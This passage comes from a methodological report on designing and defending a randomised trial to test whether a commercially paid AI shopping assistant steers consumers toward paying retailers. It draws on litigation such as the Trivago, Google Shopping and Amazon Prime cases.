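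### Freezing the version

If the owner updates the deployed assistant during the trial but not the neutral counterpart, the comparison will mix the effect of the payments with the effect of the update. If the owner updates both at once, the comparison stays fair, but the result will average the effects of two versions. Suppose the steering effect is 8 points for the first 1,100 people in each arm and 2 points for the remaining 600, who use a new version. The trial's overall estimate will be 5.9 points, which is too low for the old version and too high for the new one.

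Specifying the model does not ensure that the chatbot being tested stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to keep using a fixed one. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm which version was answering. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several changes of the underlying model. Even if the model is fixed, the system prompt and the retrieval system can change.

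The authority therefore asks the owner to serve all trial accounts from frozen copies of the model, system prompt and ranking rules, and to keep those accounts out of the owner's A/B tests. Prices and stock can't be frozen, because participants are ordering real products. The authority records them and assigns equal numbers of people to each arm every day, so that a sale at one retailer affects all the arms alike. It also sends the same scripted messages to the frozen copy and to ordinary accounts, to check that the public version still behaves much like the one on trial.

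Freezing the assistant reveals to the owner which accounts are in the trial, and the owner could then make the assistant behave better for them. To prevent this, the authority could reveal only the accounts that need the neutral counterpart, so that people using the deployed assistant look like any other customers. But the authority would then have to accept updates during the trial, require the owner to apply them to both versions at once, and report the effect before and after each update. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends reporting at least the approximate version and the date of each test, so readers know when they should not assume that a model still behaves the same way.

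### Finishing before the model retires

According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 will shut down on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months later. An 18-month experiment, the longest the CMA mentions, would outlast the model even if it began on the model's release day. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and three months' notice for specialised variants, including chat models, but it may give as little as two weeks for previews.

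A finished trial can also become impossible to repeat. Greubel and colleagues ran their fund experiment on GPT-5 mini in April and May 2026, and OpenAI is due to shut down that model on 11 December. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so an authority that might need to repeat its test should ask early about this option.

Most of the 18 months goes on planning, negotiation and analysis. Collecting the data can be quick. Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,209 people in eight days for their first study and 803 in three days for their second. At those rates, recruiting 5,100 people would take three to five weeks, though regular users of one assistant will be harder to find than people who read e-books. The authority should therefore freeze the assistant only when it is ready to recruit, after agreeing the protocol, building the payment system and running the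 pilot.

### Accounts with a history

A new account has no history for the assistant to use in personalising its answers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared ordinary tests, which start without history, with answers that 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini received in their own accounts. It concluded that these tests fail to capture how chatbots behave in practice.

A realistic history is hard to invent because users do not choose most of what a chatbot remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people and found no request from the user to remember anything in 96% of cases. About half contained psychological information, such as the user's goals or fears.

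The authority avoids the problem by letting participants use their own accounts. Random assignment should give the arms similar account histories on average. The neutral counterpart must also have access to these histories, or the comparison would include the effect of personalisation. After the trial, each participant deletes the trial conversations from their account's memory.

Real histories also have a drawback, which is that past steering may have shaped them. If the assistant has been steering someone toward a paying retailer for a year, her account will show that she often shops there. The neutral counterpart may then recommend that retailer because she seems to like it. The test will therefore measure the effect the payments have today but miss some of the effect they have had since she joined.

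If participants cannot use their own accounts, the authority can give new accounts a history. The DeepMind study used two methods. One group filled in a survey, which took a median of 26 minutes, and a language model turned the answers into a summary for the chatbot. For another group, the chatbot received summaries of each participant's earlier conversations in the trial. Both groups felt better known by the chatbot than the control group did.

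On the first day, however, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group. Personalisation may not be the reason, because one group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions on how to personalise may explain the difference. Willingness to take advice rose in every group over the five days. These conversations were about relationships, but if willingness also rises with repeated use in shopping, a single session with a newly prepared account will underestimate how much an assistant influences its regular users.

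### Participants who ask another chatbot

A participant might ask ChatGPT which kettle to buy, or have it answer the survey for her. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often participants use ChatGPT in studies. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a popular research panel. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions. Just 5% of the people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

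At that rate, the problem is negligible. If 1% of participants let another chatbot choose for them, and that chatbot favours no retailer, a 5-point effect shrinks to 4.95 points. Sehgal and colleagues found more use of ChatGPT in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate could be higher in a shopping trial. They could not see what people did with other chatbots.

Banning other chatbots, as Salvi and colleagues did, is sensible but hard to enforce. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions that broke an explicit ban and for which the researchers running the studies had decided whether to pay. Those researchers paid for all 60. Prolific's detector checks only written answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers.

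Banning participants from using other chatbots would also make the trial less realistic, because real shoppers can ask for a second opinion. The authority therefore allows it. Afterwards, it asks participants whether they used another chatbot, promises to pay them regardless of their answer, and keeps them all in the analysis. People using the search page may seek outside advice more often than people with an assistant. This could distort the comparison between the assistant and search, but should matter less when both groups have an assistant.

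### If the owner supplies no neutral counterpart

Without the neutral counterpart, the authority can still compare the deployed assistant with the search page and report that people who use the assistant order from paying retailers more often than people who search. But it can't attribute the difference to the payments, because the assistant might favour those eight retailers for being well known or for delivering faster.

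Adding products for which nobody pays would help separate these explanations. Farronato and colleagues similarly included personal care products, a category in which Amazon had no brands of its own. Suppose the eight retailers pay for promotion of kettles but not of light bulbs. For kettles, 32% of people order from the eight with the assistant and 22% with search, a difference of 10 points. For light bulbs, 25% do so with the assistant and 21% with search, a difference of 4 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 6 points, which is an estimate of what the payments add, provided that the assistant would otherwise favour the eight retailers equally for both products. If each participant buys only one of the two products, this estimate needs about four times as many people in total as a direct comparison of the same precision.

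Testers could also edit the live product. Farronato and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that hid Amazon's own brands as they shopped on the real site. Removing products changes the page in other ways, so for another group the extension hid the same number of products at random. *Self-Preferencing and Consumer Welfare* (2025), their entry in a public registry, also describes a control group whose browsing the extension only monitored.

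An authority could use a browser extension to hide paying retailers' offers in the assistant's answers. But this would measure how people choose when they see none of those offers, and a neutral assistant would still show some of them. The extension also could not easily rewrite a sentence that praises a paying retailer or restore an offer that the retrieval system had left out.

Recruitment would be harder too. The Amazon extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. In the researchers' survey, 52% of respondents shopped mainly on a computer and 76% of those used Chrome, so about 40% met both conditions. Of the 2,779 people who qualified and consented, 1,549 completed the shopping tasks and 903 finished the whole study. To get 5,100 orders at the same completion rate for the shopping tasks, the authority would need more than 9,000 people to consent.

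The authority could also build its own neutral version from the same model through the developer's API, but comparing it with the deployed assistant would be risky. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the consumer websites and the APIs, within seconds of each other. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs. Adding system prompts circulated online or changing the available settings did not reliably remove the gap. These were general tests, not shopping questions, but they suggest that the authority's version could differ from the deployed assistant for reasons unrelated to payment.

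It is safer to build both versions through the API, one with the sales instructions and one without, but the authority would then be testing only an imitation of the chatbot. In the invented case, the authority would choose the comparison with search, add the light bulbs, and use the contracts and ranking rules to support its explanation.

### What the authority may conclude

The table assumes that the owner supplied the neutral counterpart and that 20% of its users ordered from a paying retailer. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for 1,700 people per arm. If the authority had to compare the assistant with search alone, the first two rows would support claims only about the effect of using the assistant, not the effect of the payments.

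It is quite plausible that a chatbot could steer shoppers without measurably harming them. In their Amazon study, Farronato and colleagues estimated that moving Amazon's own brands down the search results would slightly reduce the benefit to consumers, because some shoppers prefer those brands. The estimate comes from an economic model, not directly from the experiment, and one of the three researchers took a job at Amazon after they had finished the work. Still, it shows that a promoted product can be a good choice. In the invented case, retailers that don't pay may lose sales even if no shopper loses money, which matters to an authority that also protects competition.

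Detecting a small effect may require a trial on the chatbot owner's real customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports that an online retailer randomised about 44,000 customers over two months, two-thirds of them to the treatment group, to test a chatbot that answered questions before purchase. With the same size and split, and a 20% baseline, a trial could reliably detect an effect of about 1.1 percentage points.

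| Invented result | What the authority may conclude | What it may not conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect: 35% order from a paying retailer with the deployed assistant, 15 points more (12 to 18) | The payments and commercial instructions substantially change where people like these participants buy | That the effect is equally large for all users or for expensive products, or that everyone it moved was worse off | Use the result in the case, and check the overpayment |
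| Small effect: 24%, or 4 points more (1 to 7) | The payments probably move some orders | That the effect reaches the 5 points the authority set as its threshold, or that it is too small to matter across a million orders | Seek a larger trial with the owner's customers |
| Null result: 20.5%, or 0.5 points more (2 fewer to 3 more) | An effect of 5 points or more is unlikely under the conditions of the trial | That the assistant is unbiased, that long-term use has no effect, or that the owner has disclosed the payments properly | Drop the claim of a large effect, but pursue any false statement or missing disclosure |
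| Effect without measurable harm: 15 points more, with an average overpayment 20p higher (30p lower to 70p higher) | The assistant steers people, and the trial did not show that they pay more for the same product | That nobody lost money, since the average loss could be as much as 70p an order, or that people bought the product that suited them best | Rely on the changed decisions where the law does not require proof of loss, and examine the effect on retailers that do not pay |

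## How experimental evidence is contested in proceedings

If the shopping assistant's owner disputes the experiment, its lawyers will question nearly every choice in the protocol, and a judge may have to decide which side's expert to believe. The closest decided cases concern websites, but the same arguments about algorithms, comparisons and consumer surveys would arise in a case about a chatbot.

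### Trivago's highlighted offers

Trivago compares hotel prices from many booking sites and highlights one offer for each hotel in large green type. The booking sites bid on how much to pay Trivago for each click on their offers. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had misled people into thinking that the highlighted offer was the cheapest or otherwise better than the rest.

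The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and Trivago each called a computer science expert. Trivago supplied data for four cities on three dates. The experts agreed that in 66.8% of listings, Trivago had highlighted an offer that was not the cheapest. The price difference was often small. In nearly half of those listings, the highlighted offer cost at most 1% more than the cheapest, and the gap was more than 10% in only about 12% of all listings. But the ACCC did not have to prove how much anyone had lost, so the judge could rely on how often Trivago highlighted a more expensive offer.

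The experts disagreed about how much the payments affected which offers Trivago highlighted. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a model to predict the highlighted offers. The payment had a relative importance of 53% to 59% in that model, and the room price about 1%. Trivago's expert, Parkes, changed the inputs to the algorithm to see which offer would win. This method gave the price a relative importance of 46% to 60% and the payment 34% to 45%.

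Parkes explained the difference with an analogy about renting. If every flat in a neighbourhood costs about the same because nobody would visit an overpriced one, a model like Bajanov's will give much more weight to natural light than to rent, even though rents are similar because tenants care about them. The judge did not choose between the methods, since they addressed different questions and the payment was very significant in both. An authority should likewise check whether its conclusion about a chatbot still holds under the other side's method.

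Trivago appealed, arguing in part that Bajanov's model used only the algorithm's results and not its code. In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), the appeal judges answered that Trivago had given no cogent reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm works from its results. This ruling should help authorities that test chatbots with scripted users. However, the ACCC also had Trivago's own data, and Parkes had agreed that payment best explained why a more expensive offer won.

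Trivago also argued that a high bid was a sign of a good offer. Its economist, Smith, reasoned that a booking site can afford to pay more per click if more of its clicks lead to bookings. The judge gave this "very little weight" because Smith had not used data to check whether higher bids went with better offers. Parkes collected data on 85 listings where the highlighted offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. The highlighted offers tended to have better features, such as free cancellation or breakfast. But Parkes had not estimated what the features were worth, and had left out offers that Trivago never displayed because the bids were too low.

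The shopping assistant's owner may argue that the retailers who pay it give better service. It would need evidence of what that service is worth to shoppers. The authority needs the same evidence before it can count the full price difference as a loss to shoppers.

Neither side's consumer evidence included an experiment. The ACCC's behavioural economist, Slonim, applied published research on how people take shortcuts when they have too many options. The judge excluded the passages that did not explain how Slonim's expertise led to the opinion, and accepted the rest. Slonim had considered only leisure travellers, which limited the evidence but did not make it inadmissible. After *Compass Banca*, general research like this may not be enough in an EU case about persuasion.

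The ACCC could also use figures Trivago gave it during the investigation. Over 13 months, people clicked on a highlighted offer in 20 million sessions, while the full list of deals appeared in 4.7 million. These figures came from real customers and supported the ACCC's point about prominence.

Trivago called none of its staff as witnesses, so the judge would not accept its written description of how it scored the quality of booking sites' pages. A chatbot company that relies on an internal quality score should expect to need a witness who can explain it. The court later ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

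### Google's experiments on its own search page

In the Google Shopping case, both sides had experimental data. In 2011 the European Commission asked Microsoft to remove boxes of product results from Bing for one group of users and keep them for another. Google later ran a similar "ablation" experiment, removing the shopping boxes from its own results. According to Google, both experiments showed that the boxes had very little effect on visits to competing comparison sites.

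The General Court of the European Union held in 2021 that this evidence was insufficient, in its *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, Extended Composition)*. The Commission had objected to the combination of Google promoting its own service in boxes and its ranking algorithms pushing competing services down the ordinary results. The experiment removed the boxes for one group but left the competitors demoted for both, so it could not measure the effect of the demotion.

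The estimated effect of Google's conduct can depend heavily on which practices the comparison removes. In a hypothetical example, a competitor gets 100 clicks when it ranks near the top without a box on the page, 20 when it ranks low without a box, and 18 when it ranks low with one. Removing only the box gives an estimated loss of 2 clicks, while removing both the box and the low ranking gives a loss of 82.

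Google appealed, arguing that each practice was lawful on its own, so removing the boxes was enough to remove the alleged abuse. This is a reasonable argument about how Google could comply, but the experiment still did not measure the combined effect of the two practices. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the right comparison would have removed both practices. It also held that the Commission could rely on a range of evidence and did not always have to make such a comparison. The Commission had used traffic records and statements from nine groups that ran comparison sites.

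These rulings concern abuse of a dominant position and do not bind a court in a consumer case, but their reasoning applies well to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot's owner submits an A/B test in which removing the sponsored box barely changed what people bought. If the retrieval system favoured paying retailers in both groups, the test could have missed most of the steering.

### When a court may order a survey

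Gut Springenheide, a German company, sold eggs under the description "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs", although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The company complained that a court had found the description misleading without any expert opinion. This led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96), *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1998).

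The Court of Justice of the European Union said that national judges should generally be able to decide what an average consumer would expect. A judge who has particular difficulty may order a survey or an expert report if national law allows it. National law also determines what percentage of misled consumers is enough. The court repeated that judges may order such evidence in *Estée Lauder* (C-220/98), a case about the name of a cosmetic product.

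A company therefore cannot defeat a case in an EU court just because the authority has no survey, but a survey will not necessarily decide the case either, since there is no EU-wide threshold that survey results must meet. A judge can easily imagine reading an egg box but may find it much harder to imagine thousands of different conversations with a chatbot, which is a good reason to ask for expert evidence.

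### Consumer tests and experts in American courts

The FTC needs consumer testing to prove that an advertisement implies a claim only when the claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), about whether cheese advertisements exaggerated the product's calcium content, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the FTC always needs a survey.

A sound copy test surveys people from the intended audience, avoids leading questions and has a control group. Suppose 45% of people who see the slogan "an expert in your pocket" think that payments do not affect the chatbot's advice. If 30% of a control group shown a plain description think so too, the slogan accounts for only 15 percentage points. In the federal courts of the western states, flaws in a survey usually reduce the weight it is given rather than keep it out of the trial.

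Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires judges to screen experts before they testify. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and apply a reliable method reliably to the case. Judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other experts accept it.

In August 2025 Judge John Chun applied this screening to exclude the testimony of Craig Rosenberg, an expert Amazon wanted to call in a case brought by the FTC. The FTC accused Amazon of using dark patterns to enrol people in its Prime subscription and make it hard to cancel. Rosenberg's report described "dark patterns" as an ambiguous term and clarity as difficult to measure, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Human Factors Expert's Testimony on Dark Patterns Excluded*. MLex's *Amazon 'dark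 patterns' expert disqualified by US judge in win for FTC* (2025) reports that Chun called it "circular reasoning" to base conclusions on experience without explaining how the experience led to them.

The judge did allow Amazon's other expert, Ronald Wilcox, to testify about a consumer survey that supported the company, as Swift (2025) reports in *Amazon loses 'dark patterns' expert in approaching trial against US FTC*. The judge found Wilcox's methods reliable and widely accepted. An authority may be unable to have a company's survey excluded, so it should prepare to answer the survey at trial. *Former Workers Can Be Experts In FTC's Amazon Prime Trial* (Koenig, 2025) reports that four former Amazon user-experience workers could testify as both fact and expert witnesses. In a chatbot case, former staff who wrote the system prompt might be equally valuable.

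In a separate case, *De Coster v. Amazon.com* (2025), the same judge refused to exclude an economist's testimony after considering the model's error rate, its assumptions and the differences between sellers. An expert presenting a chatbot trial should be ready for similar questions about false alarms, dropout and differences between users.

### Attacks on a chatbot study

The table lists the objections that the assistant's owner is most likely to raise.

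| Attack | Best reply | What remains of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The participants were not typical customers | They already used the assistant, and random assignment made the groups comparable | Little against a finding that it steers people; much more against an estimate of total losses |
| The task was artificial | Participants had a real chance of receiving what they ordered, and the firm's sales records show a similar pattern | Some, especially if the authority applies the result to expensive products |
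| The comparison was wrong | The neutral counterpart lacked every practice in the allegation and was otherwise the same | Very strong if the authority could compare the assistant only with search |
| The firm no longer uses that version | The case concerns what the firm did at the time | Little against a penalty for past conduct; more against an order to change the current version |
| Nobody can reproduce the results | Others can repeat the analysis from the raw data, and a second trial found a similar effect | Strong if the model has gone and the records are incomplete |
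| Another AI model coded the conversations | The main result counts orders, and people checked a random sample of the codes | Almost none against the orders; strong against a count of manipulative messages |

The objection to the comparison is the most serious, because better statistics cannot correct for the wrong control group. It is easiest to address before the experiment begins. The CMA strongly encourages firms that plan to submit their own experiments to discuss the design with it early, and an authority could likewise ask the assistant's owner to comment on the neutral version used as the control. An owner that approved the comparison will find it hard to reject it later. Early discussion also gives the owner time to change the assistant, so the authority should first secure a copy of the current version or require the owner to keep one.

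A trial of one version of an assistant provides little evidence on its own about the next version. The Trivago judge examined four periods separately because the website had changed. He found that Trivago had presented itself as an impartial price comparison service until 2 July 2018, but that the ACCC had not established this for the later period. The assistant's owner could similarly argue that a new disclosure ended any breach. The authority would then need evidence from after the change, perhaps from a smaller trial or a set of scripted conversations.

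A second trial reproduces a chatbot study if it finds a similar effect, even if the chatbot's sentences differ. The invented trial found a 15-point effect with 1,700 people in each arm. If the true effect stayed the same, a second trial of the same size would usually give a result within about 4 points of the first. A result of 12 points would therefore be consistent with the first trial, but a result of 3 points would need explaining. If the chatbot's owner has deleted the version that was tested, the authority can't run a second trial on it, but can still let the owner's experts recalculate the results from the original records.

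Coding by a language model is weakest where the categories are vague. An authority should not build its main allegation on a category like "manipulative", because in the Google DeepMind study the model and human raters often disagreed about harder cases. The authority should also disclose who or what did the coding. During the Trivago hearing, it emerged that a consulting firm had given Parkes substantial help with the reports. The judge was satisfied that the opinions were Parkes's own, but said that the reports should preferably have described the firm's role.

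Even a trial that withstands all these objections does not decide the legal question. The CMA's paper uses "causality" only for statistical comparisons within an experiment, and leaves open what an individual case requires. The owner could accept the 15 points and still dispute whether the practice is unfair.

### What the company may see

The CMA must disclose the basis of its provisional decision so that the firm can respond. This disclosure may include an experiment's dataset and research materials. The firm's experts will want the protocol and every change to it, the questionnaire, the analysis code, and records of every participant who dropped out.

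In Google Shopping, Google complained that it had not been able to comment on one of the Commission's calculations. The General Court rejected the complaint because the Commission had used the calculation only to respond to Google's own analysis, not as part of its proof. An authority that relies on a trial to prove its case should therefore expect to have to disclose the trial's calculations.

Companies must also disclose evidence. In its *Order granting FTC's Motion for Sanctions* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington gave the FTC 90 more days to investigate material that Amazon had recently produced. The FTC had accused Amazon of systematically abusing claims of legal privilege.

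Transcripts are difficult to share because participants reveal personal details. Replacing a woman's name with a number does not make her anonymous if she mentions her employer, her small town and her baby's illness. Data protection law still applies if someone could identify her from these details. If the authority's file gives the exact time of each conversation, the assistant's owner could also find the matching account in its own logs and learn how that customer answered the confidential survey.

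The CMA cannot withhold the evidence just because it contains private information. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it must consider whether disclosing details of someone's private affairs could significantly harm that person, and how far the disclosure is necessary. It can often limit the harm by giving access only to named outside advisers, or by letting them analyse the data in a secure room without taking copies.

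The CMA could give the owner a table of orders, prices and coded answers, with the times rounded. The owner's outside experts could read the full transcripts in the secure room and check the coding. If the CMA relies on a particular conversation, the owner itself must see enough of it to respond, but usually doesn't need to know who the shopper was.

The authority has to plan for disclosure before it recruits anyone, since it cannot promise participants that nobody else will read their conversations. The consent form should say that advisers to a company involved in the research may read the transcripts, which it can do without revealing what the trial is testing. The authority should also tell participants not to mention other people's names or medical details unless they need to. Deleting the transcripts as soon as the trial ends would protect privacy better, but would leave the authority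 unable to defend its coding if the owner disputed it.

### Judgments and settlements

The Amazon case ended before any court decided whether the company's page designs tricked people. On 17 September 2025, Judge Chun ruled that Amazon had violated the "plain text" of the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the main terms of Prime, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). The ruling depended on the order of the screens, so the FTC did not need an experiment to win on that point.

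Amazon settled about a week later for $2.5 billion, as JURIST reports in *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*. It can no longer use a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping", according to Katten's *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement*. The settlement does not establish that the button steered anyone, and no court decided how much weight Wilcox's survey deserved. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of a bigger loss, so another authority should not cite the $2.5 billion as evidence of how well dark patterns work.

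A finding after full litigation is more useful to others. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) concerns UK claims that followed the Google Shopping decision, brought partly by companies that had complained to the Commission. These companies could start from a decision that the EU courts had already examined. But a court tests only the evidence that the parties dispute. Trivago's lawyers challenged very little of Slonim's admitted evidence, so the judge's acceptance of it is not a thorough scientific review.

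Litigation is also slow. The ACCC sued Trivago in August 2018, and the court did not set the penalty until April 2022. Google's final appeal failed seven years after the Commission's decision. A settlement might change a chatbot within months.

In the UK, a firm that settles under the CMA's direct enforcement procedure admits the infringement, but a firm that offers undertakings does not have to. Either way, no court has to examine the experiment. The authority can still publish the method and results, along with the firm's criticisms, so that independent researchers can check them.
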